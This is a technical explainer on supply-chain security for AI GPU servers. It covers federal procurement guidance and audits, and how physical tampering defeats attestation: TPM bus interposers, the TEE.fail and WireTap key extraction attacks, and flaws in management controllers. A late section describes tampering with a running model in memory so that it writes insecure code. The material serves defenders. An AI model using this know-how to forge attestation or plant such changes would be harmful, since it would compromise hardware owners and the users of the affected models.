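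The guide is voluntary for companies. A server maker that sells to an agency takes on duties only through its contract, and Boyens and colleagues warn that different agencies may make conflicting demands of the same supplier. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a council to coordinate these demands. The council's work can also lead to orders that exclude a suspect supplier from federal purchases.

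Even for an agency, compliance is hard to define exactly. Boyens and colleagues tell each organization to adapt the guide to its size, resources and risks, and they deliberately offer no fixed route to a mature program, so two agencies could both follow the guide and ask very different things of the same server maker.

### One purchase of GPU servers

Suppose a federal research agency wants 100 GPU servers to train a model on confidential medical records. A reseller offers them for $40 million, and the manufacturer offers the same servers directly for $42 million.

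The agency starts with a *criticality analysis*, which identifies the parts that could do the most damage if somebody altered them. The GPUs, network cards and management controllers rank highest because they can all reach the records or the model's weights. Fans rank lower because a fan can stop a server by failing but can't copy its data. Without this ranking, the agency might spend as much effort on the fans as on the network cards.

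The agency then assesses suppliers by asking who owns each bidder, where it gets its parts and who stores the servers before delivery. NIST has offered a fillable questionnaire for this since December 2025. Some answers can end a bid immediately. For example, US law generally bans agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by Huawei, ZTE and certain other Chinese companies. *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026) describes this rule. It was published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told GAO that manufacturers were reluctant to reveal their own suppliers, so an agency can know who made a switch but not who made the chips inside it.

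In this example, the reseller can't say which warehouse held the servers and won't issue delta certificates for the memory it adds. The maker agrees to these contract terms:

- platform certificates that list the GPUs and network cards with their serial numbers and, where possible, their public keys
- signed firmware measurements, with a reference manifest for every update
- a parts list under a confidentiality agreement
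- seal numbers sent separately from the shipment
- prompt notice if the maker discovers a compromise in its own supply chain
- the right to return any server that fails the acceptance test

These terms are one way to apply the guide's controls, which leave the choice of technology to the buyer. The agency should also decide before delivery who can accept a server that fails a check, because otherwise a project manager with a deadline may decide.

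When the servers arrive, staff check the seals, run the certificate and firmware checks on an isolated network, and open a few servers at random. Suppose 97 pass and three have network cards that don't match their certificates. The maker explains that it replaced three faulty cards before shipping and forgot to update the certificates. The agency holds those servers until the maker signs new records and the new cards pass their own checks.

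The C-SCRM plan stays in force after that. When a GPU fails two years later, the repair contractor has to supply a part that meets the original terms, and the agency updates its record. When the agency retires the servers, it erases the drives and records who took the hardware, since someone could resell a discarded GPU as new.

### A risk score that doesn't add up

The agency still has to decide whether the maker's terms are worth another $2 million. The guide's method is to estimate the risk with and without them. Diamond and colleagues give a short example in SP 1800-34, for their hypothetical company that received counterfeit servers from a reseller:

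| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| "Impact" | 30%, the chance that attackers pick the company and get in |
| "Likelihood" | 40%, the chance that nobody notices the compromise |
| Overall score, from multiplying the two | High |
| Acceptable level of risk | Low (under 25%) |
| Chosen response: demand more provenance information | Cost up 20%, impact down 20% |
| Chosen response: change supplier | Cost up 40%, impact down 80% |
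| Estimated remaining risk | 10% |

The table's formula multiplies the two percentages, which gives 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%. That is less than half the acceptable limit, so under the formula the company had no reason to act. The "High" rating would make sense if somebody had compared 30% and 40% with the limit separately instead of multiplying them.

The entry called "impact" is also a probability, but it should describe the harm, such as the value of the stolen data. If the 40% is the chance that an intrusion goes unnoticed, 12% is the chance of an unnoticed intrusion. Most companies would find that chance alarming for their most valuable data and tolerable for data of little value, but the 25% limit is the same for both.

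The remaining risk is also unclear. If each response reduces whatever "impact" is left, the 30% falls to 30% × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4.8%, and multiplying by 40% gives about 2%, not 10%. Boyens and colleagues define likelihood as the chance that a threat exploits a weakness within a given time, but the table gives no time period, so a 12% chance could be per purchase or over ten years, which are very different risks.

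The example only illustrates the format, and Diamond and colleagues encourage readers to develop their own. But it shows how easily a score based on judgment can look like a calculation. Better arithmetic would only partly help with rare attacks, because nobody has good data to put into it. Suppose an agency tests 300 servers and finds no tampering. Even if the tests catch every alteration and the servers are independent of each other, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate the agency would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of finding nothing. If the tests catch only half of all alterations, the true rate could be 2%.

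An agency can avoid some of this false precision by asking how likely an attack would have to be for the extra protection to pay for itself. Say a theft of the records and the model would cost $500 million, and the maker's terms would halve the chance of one. The terms are worth $2 million if

p × 0.5 × $500 million > $2 million

so *p*, the chance of a theft under the reseller's terms, has to exceed 0.8%, or 1 in 125. The executives still have to judge whether the chance is that high, but they can now see which assumption decides the purchase. If they think it could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, they should admit that the estimate doesn't settle the question and decide how much they would pay to avoid the worst case.

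### What auditors found

GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020) is the broadest review of whether agencies follow NIST's advice. GAO's auditors chose seven basic practices from NIST guidance, including the 2015 edition of SP 800-161, and compared them with the policies and procedures of 23 civilian agencies:

| Practice | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
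| Executive oversight | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Agency-wide strategy | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| A way to identify and document supply chains | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Agency-wide risk assessments | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Reviews of potential suppliers | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Security requirements for suppliers | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Procedures to detect counterfeit or compromised products before use | 3 | 0 | 20 |

Fourteen of the 23 agencies had none of the practices. Across all 23, only 16 of a possible 161 were fully in place, and GAO made 145 recommendations, equal to the number of gaps. Agencies most often said they lacked federal guidance, and several were waiting for the new council to issue some. GAO pointed out that NIST's guide had existed since 2015 and that the White House budget office had required agencies to manage these risks since 2016.

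This is strong evidence that agencies had not set up the process, but much weaker evidence about their equipment, because GAO examined documents and interviewed officials but did not test any hardware. An agency with a careful purchasing team but no written procedure would have scored badly.

Progress since then has been slow and uneven. In 2021, HSToday reported GAO's finding that no agency had fully implemented its recommendations. The Defense Department, which was not among the 23 agencies, did better. It had fully implemented four practices and partly implemented three, according to GAO's *DOD Needs to Fully Implement Foundational Practices to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2023). The department finished its strategy in July 2024. GAO still lists its recommendations on supplier reviews and counterfeit detection as open, but the latest information it cites from the department is also from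 July 2024.

Audits published in 2026 describe agencies that have policies but don't apply them consistently:

- *Energy Department.* The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy's Exposure to Information Technology* (2026) found progress, but the department did not always assess what it bought, including products from vendors under foreign ownership or influence.
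- *Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).* The supply chain controls were due by December 2021. The agency ordered their use in November 2023, and by July 2025 it had still not added them to all its system security plans.
- *Small Business Administration.* The agency fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas of security, and FedScoop names supply chain risk management among the weak ones.

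The Department of Veterans Affairs says it completed its C-SCRM strategy in fiscal 2025, FedScoop reported. These reviews used different tests from GAO's in 2020, so they can't be combined into a new compliance rate. They suggest that more agencies now have strategies and policies, but that agencies now fall short mainly in applying them to individual purchases and systems.

### Better decisions or more paperwork?

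The best argument for the guide is that agencies following it have to ask about a supplier while they can still choose another. The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that routine assessments might have led Energy Department sites to monitor some vendors, review them regularly or replace them. That is plausible, but the audit summary gives no example of a purchase that assessments would have changed.

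A more concrete benefit of inventories is that they help agencies find banned equipment. When GAO asked six departments to search for banned Chinese equipment in late 2025, the Defense Department found three devices on its network, which it has blocked from outside access while it removes them. But an inventory doesn't ensure that officials act on what it finds. A 2019 inventory found more than 300 banned video surveillance devices on the department's networks, over 40% of them in secure spaces. Officials discussed the risk in 2021 but, according to GAO, took no further action at that time because they couldn't agree on what to do.

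One possible criticism of the guide is the number of documents it calls for. An agency with four missions and 50 systems would need 65: three at the top level, 12 at the mission level and 50 system plans. The EPA's delay was largely due to documents of this kind. Staff had to transfer the system plans to the new controls one at a time, in software that the vendor didn't update until March 2025. The EPA Office of Inspector General rated the agency's security program at Level 4 of 5 overall, which the White House budget office considers effective, even though the agency could not track its supply chain controls on any of the three vendor-operated systems the auditors checked.

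Agencies and inspectors general have told GAO that some FISMA measures do not always evaluate security programs accurately, FEDweek reports. In partial response, NIST's 2026 guide to system plans encourages agencies to use live dashboards and rely less on "static, point-in-time documentation", according to MeriTalk. A dashboard can show that a plan is out of date, but it can also show a control as complete only because someone marked it complete.

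Defenders can fairly reply that poor implementation isn't the guide's fault, and that an agency can't assess its suppliers consistently without writing down how. But the audits mostly measure whether agencies have the process, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the process catches altered hardware.

A simple way to test whether supplier assessments affect purchases would be to record each decision before and after the assessment. The purchasing team would first write down its preferred bidder and terms, then note any changes. If almost nothing changed over several hundred purchases, the assessments would appear to have little effect on those decisions, although they might still discourage bad suppliers from bidding.

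A trial could compare agencies that follow the guide with other agencies by slipping altered servers into ordinary deliveries, some with a swapped network card and some with changed firmware, without telling the receiving staff. This would be fairer and more informative than counting the counterfeits that agencies find, because a better program might find more. If agencies that follow the guide caught 60% of the altered servers and the others caught 30%, about 42 altered servers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The trial would need more if several went to the same agency, since one good inspector could catch them all.

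## Which physical changes leave the attestation report unchanged?

An attestation report covers only the code and settings that the machine measures and the parts that can identify themselves, so a physical change that affects neither leaves the report unchanged. Somebody could therefore have altered a delivered server even if every part on the factory's list appears to be present, nobody has stolen a key, and all the signatures, hashes and serial numbers match.

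Five kinds of change can escape notice in this way, each because a different assumption fails:

| Physical change | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| An added part that no list mentions | The inventory covers everything in the machine |
| An interposer on a *bus*, the wires that carry messages between chips | Messages arrive as the sender wrote them |
| An altered cable, connector, voltage regulator or power supply | A part without an identity can't do serious harm |
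| A substitute that repeats the expected serial number | Only the original part can report that number |
| A flaw that existed before the factory signed | The machine was sound when the factory made its record |

### A part that no list mentions

An inventory program finds parts by querying them for their identity. Network cards and drives respond, but a chip soldered onto existing wires doesn't have to. Diamond and colleagues list the insertion of unexpected hardware among the risks their project addresses, but their comparison omits any part that doesn't report its presence.

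Firmware measurements may still expose the added part, depending on what it does. If it rewrites the server's stored startup code, the code's hash changes, but if it only copies data from a wire, every hash stays the same. A more sophisticated implant could supply the original code when the server measures it and different code when the server runs it. Designers can prevent this by having the server copy the code into protected memory, then hash and run that copy.

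The most famous public allegation of an added chip is a 2018 news story alleging that China used a tiny chip to infiltrate US companies. *FPIC* (2022), which presents a set of circuit board images for inspection software, cites the story. It is weak evidence that anyone has fitted such a chip, because the companies named in it denied it and outsiders were given no chip to examine. The NSA's newsletter is much better evidence that governments alter equipment in transit.

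### Cables, connectors and power parts

If someone replaces a plain copper cable with a similar one that contains a hidden circuit, the verifier still receives the same responses from the same GPUs and network cards. The circuit might copy the traffic or interrupt it at a chosen moment. It could also be hidden in a connector, which is smaller.

A chip's security can depend on its voltage, so power parts can be a risk even though they carry no data. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) extracted a secret from an AMD processor by briefly disturbing its power supply. This showed that whoever controls the voltage may be able to defeat protections that no software attack could reach. The researchers had physical access to the computer and used their own equipment, so they did not show that a replacement regulator could carry out the attack inside a working server.

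A chip's power use also varies with the work it is doing. A malicious voltage regulator is well placed to record these variations, but extracting useful secrets from the recording would be difficult.

A careless swap of a power supply may show up as a different serial number, but voltage regulators are usually soldered to the board and appear in no inventory. For these parts, the buyer has to rely on custody controls and visual inspection of the board.

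### A substitute with the right serial number

A counterfeit network card can have the same serial number as the original. TPMs have a similar identifier, a four-byte code for the chip's manufacturer and model. In *TPM Genie*, a study for NCC Group, Boone (2018) calls this code no better than a serial number, because a device on the TPM's bus can return any value.

Boone also considers a complete imitation TPM that behaves like a real one but is controlled by an attacker. The TPM challenge in a full platform certificate check would expose it. But in 2018 Boone could not find any driver (the software an operating system uses to communicate with a device) that checked the endorsement key's certificate before using the TPM.

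If an intruder copies a card's serial number and the original card is still in use, two cards report the same number. A buyer with thousands of servers can search its inventory for duplicates, and a manufacturer could search across all the customers who register their equipment. These searches cost almost nothing, but they fail if the intruder has destroyed the original or kept it switched off.

### How TPM Genie falsified measurements

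Boone built TPM Genie, an interposer for the bus between a computer's processor and its TPM. The TPM can't detect whether somebody has changed a hash on the way to it.

The server with the EN-200 network card shows the effect. Its startup firmware should have the hash 7c1a. Suppose an intruder alters the firmware, so that its hash becomes b3f0, and also puts an interposer on the TPM's bus:

| | Altered firmware only | Altered firmware and interposer |
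|---|---|---|
| Hash that the processor sends | b3f0 | b3f0 |
| Hash that the TPM receives | b3f0 | 7c1a |
| Value of register 0 | H(0 \|\| b3f0) | H(0 \|\| 7c1a) |
| Comparison with the manifest | No match | Match |

The server's event log should still show b3f0, but the altered firmware now running can change that entry to 7c1a because the log is unsigned. When the verifier recalculates register 0 from the log, the result matches the TPM's report. The TPM is also genuine, its endorsement key matches the platform certificate and its signature covers the verifier's nonce, so every check passes even though the server is running the intruder's code.

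Besides falsifying measurements, TPM Genie controlled the random numbers that Linux requested from the TPM, which could weaken any keys made from them. It also crashed Linux by sending a reply with a false length. Boone found about 30 memory errors of this general kind in TPM software, including Linux and startup programs. Because this software trusted the TPM's replies, an attacker who controlled the bus could use false replies to attack the computer itself.

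The experiment establishes the principle but doesn't show how easily someone could hide an interposer in a particular server. Boone used I2C, a simpler and slower bus than the one most TPMs used at the time, and left explicit support for TPM 2.0 to later work. The device was a laboratory prototype that was easy to distinguish from a normal part.

Later work suggests that modern servers are exposed too. OSFC's *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, a talk summary from an open-source firmware conference, prices the equipment for such an attack at under $30. Server designs are also becoming more modular, which makes the bus easier to reach. Boone estimated that a practiced intruder could install an interposer in seconds when the TPM sits on a plug-in card.

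### Is a physical attack on the TPM a fair test?

Some Linux developers thought critics expected the TPM to do something it was not designed for. Gunthorpe (2018), in *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, argued that the TPM's measurement registers protect against software attacks, and that only the chip's private keys are guaranteed protection from someone with physical access. Sakkinen (2018), in the same discussion, pointed out that an intruder has to open the machine, which would be difficult in a data center with armed guards.

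Both points are reasonable for an installed server, but they don't help a buyer who wants to know what happened before delivery, when the guards weren't there to protect it. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) assumes that a motivated attacker will get physical access at some point because supply chains are complex. It adds that some servers already have a programmable chip between the processor and the TPM. An attacker who took control of that chip over the network might not need physical access.

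### Protecting messages to the TPM

The processor and the TPM can defend against TPM Genie by protecting their messages. If they share a secret key, they can attach a keyed hash to each message, so that an interposer without the key can't change a measurement unnoticed. They can also encrypt any secrets they exchange. The TPM standard already allowed sessions with these protections in 2018, but made them optional for many commands, including the one that records a measurement. Boone found that developers generally left out anything optional. In its response to research on TPM bus attacks, Dell also directs software developers to encrypted sessions, so the protection depends on whether developers use them.

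An interposer present from the start can instead attack the session setup. When the processor requests the TPM's public key, the interposer supplies its own. It then has one secure session with the processor and another with the TPM, and can read and alter everything they send each other.

The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security* describes a way to detect an interposer on the TPM's bus. Linux first accepts a temporary key without knowing whether it came from the real TPM. Once the computer has started, a separate program uses the TPM's endorsement certificate to check that the TPM holds this key. If it does, the messages that Linux exchanged with the TPM since startup were safe. If it doesn't, an interposer is present and may already have read any secrets sent during startup. The temporary key changes whenever the TPM resets, so an intruder who resets the TPM to erase its measurements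 also breaks the session.

This protects messages only after Linux starts. The firmware that runs before Linux needs the same protection and has to pass on the key's identity, but the documentation doesn't specify how.

Sakkinen (2025), in a request to include changes in Linux 6.18, turned the protection off by default because it was too slow. Fenner (2025), an engineer at Google, had measured about 135 milliseconds of overhead. Fenner also objected that speeding the feature up would not solve the security problem, since an attacker could intercept all the requests instead of only some. In a review of Sakkinen's change, Fenner concluded that the feature needed more work to provide meaningful security. An administrator who relies on protected sessions should therefore confirm that they are on and that something runs the later check.

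### Tying the TPM to the processor

The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft is more thorough because it starts from a root of trust inside the processor's package, where an interposer on the circuit board can't reach. In outline:

1. The root of trust measures the early firmware and derives a DICE key that depends on it.
2. The firmware reads the TPM's public key and records it in the root of trust. The processor's certificate now shows which TPM it is using.
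3. The processor and the TPM open a protected session, with SPDM if both support it.
4. If a message goes missing or arrives altered, the firmware disables its own key until the server restarts.
5. The early firmware creates a marker in the TPM that disappears if the TPM resets. Later software can't recreate it because only the early firmware had the necessary key.

A remote verifier then compares both chips' identities with the platform certificate. An intruder might send the true measurements to a spare TPM and false ones to the real TPM. Because the processor's certificate contains the TPM's key, the verifier can identify which TPM received the true measurements.

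The draft's preferred option is simpler still. It keeps the firmware measurements in the processor's root of trust and never sends them across the bus. A verifier that uses these measurements does not need to rely on those from the TPM.

Buyers can't yet treat this as a finished solution. Public review of the draft ran until August 3, 2026, according to Trusted Computing Group's *Resource Archives*, and the draft carries a warning not to design products from it. But some of the hardware exists. *Hardware-Backed Security Using wolfTPM with SPDM*, a product page from the software company wolfSSL, lists TPMs from Nuvoton and NSING that work with the company's encrypted sessions.

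The draft also protects only one connection. It excludes interposers between the processors of a multi-processor server, attacks on the contents of memory and attacks that involve opening a chip's package. Encrypting the TPM's messages does not protect the many other connections in an AI server, such as the links between GPUs.

### Putting the TPM inside the processor

Boone considered it safest to put the TPM in the processor's package, so that there is no exposed bus. Many processors now offer a *firmware TPM*, a program that does the TPM's work in a protected part of the processor. This stops an interposer like TPM Genie.

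Replacing a separate TPM with a firmware TPM also creates a different target. Jacob and colleagues showed that, with two to three hours of physical access, they could recover everything stored in an AMD firmware TPM, including the keys. The change is still worthwhile for many buyers, because an intruder needs hours and considerable skill instead of seconds at a connector. But custody records often contain gaps of more than three hours, and a separate TPM has stronger defenses against attacks on the chip itself.

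If the TPM has to be a separate chip, Boone recommends soldering it to the board, covering it with a shield and epoxy, and running its wires through the board's inner layers. An attacker could still install an interposer, but each step makes that slower and harder to do without leaving visible signs on the board.

### Flaws that the factory signed

A factory record describes the server as the factory built it, including any mistakes. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (August 2026) describes two flaws in the reference code for TPM 2.0, which TPM makers may have used in their products. The first flaw lets an attacker make a TPM certify that a key is stored safely inside it when the key is somewhere else.

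The second concerns the challenge in which a TPM proves its identity by decrypting a secret. If an affected TPM uses an RSA key, an attacker can work out the secret by timing the TPM as it decrypts a series of chosen messages. The attack needs about one decryption per bit, or about 2,048 in total. If each takes a tenth of a second, a verifier that waits at most 100 seconds for an answer allows only about 1,000, less than half the number needed. Using elliptic-curve keys instead of RSA keys avoids the problem entirely.

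Before anyone knew of these flaws, a server with an affected TPM would have correctly passed its acceptance test, because nobody had changed the server. Buyers can update the TPM's firmware, but they should recheck its version periodically because some TPMs may allow the old firmware to be reinstalled.

A deliberate flaw would be harder to find. An engineer or factory employee could build a circuit into a GPU and design the circuit to do nothing until it receives a particular input. The GPU would still hold its genuine key, run the approved firmware and report the right hashes. Ordinary tests would miss the circuit unless they happened to supply that input. An open design doesn't rule out such a circuit.

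*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), a study funded by the US Defense Department, proposes screening chips by their power use. A computer model trained on normal chips flags any chip whose power use looks unusual. The test doesn't damage the chip or require it to have special security features, so a company could test parts before soldering them onto boards.

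The method is for mass-produced microcontrollers, which are far simpler than GPUs. A small inactive circuit would probably be much harder to detect in the power consumption of an AI processor. The comparison also needs some chips without the circuit. If the factory put it in every chip, the model would classify it as normal.

### Which other checks would help?

Encrypted links help most with interposers, such as a device in the cable between two GPUs. The device can't read encrypted traffic, and any change it makes will cause an error. It can still block or delay traffic, and the timing and size of messages may reveal some information. Encryption doesn't reveal the device if it only monitors traffic.

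Inspection is better suited than attestation to finding added parts. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* (2023) recommends keeping a board's design files so that software can compare photographs of the board with them. This comparison should reveal an extra chip in plain view. Finding a device under another component or inside a connector requires X-rays or taking the board apart.

Electrical fingerprinting can check places that a camera can't see. A part connected to a circuit board's power lines slightly changes how those lines respond to a test signal. *PDNPulse* (2022) uses this response to look for changes to a board. Such tests usually compare each board with a known-good one, which a server buyer may not have. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) studies whether a laboratory can verify a board electrically without a known-good board.

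Normal variation between boards limits this kind of test. Two sound boards may respond differently if their capacitors come from different approved makers, so the tester may need a separate reference for each batch. A test of the board also misses a malicious cable connected later.

False alarms matter when tampering is rare. Suppose one board in 1,000 is altered, and a test catches 95% of altered boards but also flags 2% of good ones. Out of 1,000 boards, it will flag about 21, of which about 20 are good. A flagged board therefore has less than a 5% chance of being altered, which is far too low to justify accusing a supplier. The test would still be useful, because inspectors could concentrate on about 21 boards instead of opening all 1,000.

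### What each method can detect

The table assumes that the first four changes happen after the factory makes its record, and that the added part doesn't report itself. "Detects" means a buyer who applies the method fully should normally find the change. For copied serial numbers, this requires a part with its own key or PUF and a signed record of the correct identity. "May detect" means the result depends on the equipment, the change or the inspector's skill.

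| Method | Added part | Interposer on the TPM's bus | Altered part with no identity | Copied serial number | Flaw before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform certificate with names and serial numbers | Cannot detect | Cannot detect | May detect | Cannot detect | Cannot detect |
| Component attestation with DICE and SPDM | Cannot detect | May detect | Cannot detect | Detects | Cannot detect |
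| Open root of trust inside the processor | Cannot detect | May detect | Cannot detect | Detects | May detect |
| Reference integrity manifest | May detect | Cannot detect | Cannot detect | May detect | May detect |
| Physically unclonable function | Cannot detect | Cannot detect | Cannot detect | Detects | Cannot detect |
| HBOM, compared with an opened server | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect |
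| Custody controls | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect | Cannot detect |
| Supplier accreditation | Cannot detect | Cannot detect | Cannot detect | Cannot detect | May detect |
| SP 800-161, through the checks it calls for | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect |
| *Additional checks* | | | | | |
| Encrypted and authenticated links | Cannot detect | Detects | May detect | Cannot detect | Cannot detect |
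| Electrical fingerprinting | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect |
| Visual and X-ray inspection of boards | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect | Cannot detect |

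## What if the root of trust, management controller or signing key is compromised?

A stolen attestation key is worse than an implant that a buyer misses. The implant affects one server, and somebody who later opens that server may still find it, but the thief can use the key on any computer. The thief's program signs the verifier's nonce together with the hashes from the manufacturer's published manifest. The signature, certificates and hashes are all correct, so the verifier accepts the report whatever the computer is running. The thief can then also obtain any decryption key that a model's owner releases to attested machines.

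Inspecting the delivered servers won't expose the theft of a key, because the server it was stolen from may be in perfect condition and the server impersonating it may be in another country.

### Three attacks through the memory slot

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption used in confidential computing, all of which place an interposer between the processor and a memory module. They affect Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

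| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Interposer made from second-hand electronics | Interposer costing under 50 euros | Setup costing under $1,000 |
| Access | Memory slot, plus control of the server's software | Motherboard, plus control of the server's software | Memory slot, plus control of the operating system's kernel |
| Intel systems affected | SGX on 3rd Gen Xeon | SGX on 3rd Gen Xeon | SGX and TDX on 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6 |
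| AMD systems affected | None reported | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP, including Zen 5 |
| What the attacker gets | Intel attestation key | Ability to read and write protected memory | Intel attestation key; keys used inside AMD virtual machines |

The processor ranges come from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed it with the University of Birmingham.

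WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the same weakness. The processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an interposer can recognize repeated values without reading them. With enough known examples, the researchers could work out a secret key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes this encryption choice as a trade-off Intel made to protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes in its older design.

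They took their key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully trusted system. With that key they could sign false SGX and TDX reports on any computer. Earlier work had put the cost of watching a server's memory traffic at around $170,000, so doing it for under $1,000 greatly widens the range of possible attackers. WireTap produced a key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three minutes for TEE.fail.

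The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from a program running in a protected virtual machine, but they don't report extracting the processor's own attestation key.

They also got past NVIDIA's confidential computing without compromising a GPU. They forged the evidence for the main processor, then presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. The customer's checks passed, but the work ran without protection.

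### Is physical access a fair exclusion?

A *threat model* is a list of the attacks that a product should resist. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such physical attacks were outside the protection it had promised in 2021, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail. AMD took the same view of Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and of TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no mitigation for either.

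This fairly describes what the companies sold. An operator with guards and cameras can keep strangers away from the memory slots. Some customers in the TEE.fail study had ignored the exclusion by trusting servers held by anonymous operators.

The reply is much less satisfactory for a server that has passed through shippers and resellers. The Hacker News (2025) points out that a supply chain attack could install the WireTap interposer, and KU Leuven says an attacker could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace. An intruder in a warehouse can also easily gain the required control of the kernel by starting the server from another disk.

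The intruder could remove the interposer after copying the key. The server would then arrive with its original parts, firmware and identity, and pass every acceptance test. None of the three teams tried this on a server in transit, but the gaps in custody during an ordinary delivery would easily provide the access and time their attacks needed.

Manufacturers that don't guarantee protection against physical attacks can still reduce the danger. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack outside the company's threat model, but AMD released fixes for it in December 2025. Intel says an integrity mode on its 5th Gen Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so the weakness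 behind TEE.fail will remain in servers already sold.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only specific processors that they know are in secure places. This stops a thief who has the key of an unlisted processor, but not one who copied a listed processor's key before delivery. To protect against a copied key, the buyer needs to generate a new one when the processor arrives, as with Caliptra's field entropy.

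### Real evidence from the wrong server

An attacker may be able to mislead a customer without stealing an attestation key. The TLS protocol encrypts most web traffic, and *attested TLS* adds evidence that the server is running approved software. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarized research showing that an attacker could divert such a connection, so that the customer verifies a legitimate server but encrypts data for a compromised one.

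The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity. It affects products including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

In this research, the evidence is genuine but describes a different machine, as in the relay attack with a hidden network card. The research doesn't show that an attacker can forge a processor's signature. A buyer who tests a new server over a direct cable on an isolated network faces less risk of diversion than a customer who reaches a rented server over the internet. An IETF working group developing a standard is adding formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to check a protocol's design.

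### The controller that checks the server

In August 2026, HD Moore, head of the security company runZero, presented new flaws in baseboard management controllers. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reports 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft advisories covering eight vendors. Moore's team used AI models to help examine 282 firmware versions and tried some of the attacks on nine physical servers.

TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reports that Moore's scans found more than 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, and that 54% of them had at least one critical vulnerability. Among 126,761 controllers inside corporate networks, nearly 29% did. Affected products include NVIDIA controller software based on the open-source project OpenBMC, so the problem extends to companies that build AI hardware. Many of the flaws require a login, according to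 TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, but an attacker could combine them with flaws that don't.

Dell's verification program is particularly exposed to this kind of flaw because it keeps its private key in the management controller, iDRAC. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) lists iDRAC among the affected products but withholds the details until manufacturers have had time to respond. It doesn't mention the theft of any factory identity key, but an intruder who controls iDRAC might not need to extract the key. If the intruder can make iDRAC sign challenges, the server will pass the identity check while iDRAC supplies a false list of memory modules.

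Checking iDRAC's firmware at startup doesn't rule out a compromise, since an attacker can exploit a flaw in genuine, correctly signed firmware after it starts running.

HPE keeps its identity keys in the TPM, so a flaw in the controller doesn't directly expose them, but the inventory is still at risk. Moore describes controllers that can read and write the main computer's memory, or supply code that the computer runs before its operating system loads. A program that checks the parts could therefore receive false information even if the buyer started it from a clean disk.

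A swapped part can also be the source of the attack. Controllers query the devices on a server's internal management bus for descriptions of themselves, and Moore found that the controllers don't authenticate the responses. A counterfeit network card could exploit an error in how the controller reads its response and take over the controller, which is supposed to help detect counterfeit parts.

Buyers should install the latest controller firmware before running a verification program and connect the controller only to an isolated management network. They should also treat a result that depends on the controller as weaker evidence than one from a component that itself signs the buyer's nonce.

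### Changing what a model does

An attacker who compromises a server could affect a model's reasoning as well as leak its weights. On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration with NVIDIA of how this could work. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that the possible routes include firmware, memory controllers and management processors, and that the host computer is the easiest target.

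Eclypsium's report includes the example of a small change that makes a model more likely to write insecure code, such as code that checks certificates less strictly. If the attacker makes the change in memory while the model is running, the weights file on disk stays the same, so an owner who compares its hash with the original will find no difference.

*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents such a compromise as invisible to traditional security controls. Eclypsium has an interest in that conclusion because it sells protection for AI infrastructure, and NVIDIA sells security features for the same market. NVIDIA knows its hardware well, so its participation makes the basic result more credible. But demonstrating what an attacker can do after getting in doesn't show how often attackers get in. An independent team would also need to test which existing controls miss the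 change.

### How many machines does one key affect?

In 2024 the security company Binarly reported that manufacturers had shipped products with test keys that controlled Secure Boot, a case known as PKfail. Many products shared a key, so anyone with its private half could approve malicious startup software on all of them. A server with such a key could pass the part of the NSA's acceptance test that checks whether Secure Boot is on, but comparing its startup measurements with a manifest could still expose the malicious software.

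Intel's *PKFail* (2024) states that all the Intel products in Binarly's report had reached end of life and would receive no updates. Owners had to find their own remedy or replace the products.

Moore also compares the keys that protect stored passwords in management controllers. Supermicro compiled one key into the firmware for a whole product family, and that key decrypts the password file of every controller in it. Lenovo's newer controllers each have their own key in a security chip, so an attacker who extracts one can decrypt only that board's file.

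| What the thief has | What the thief can imitate or approve | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
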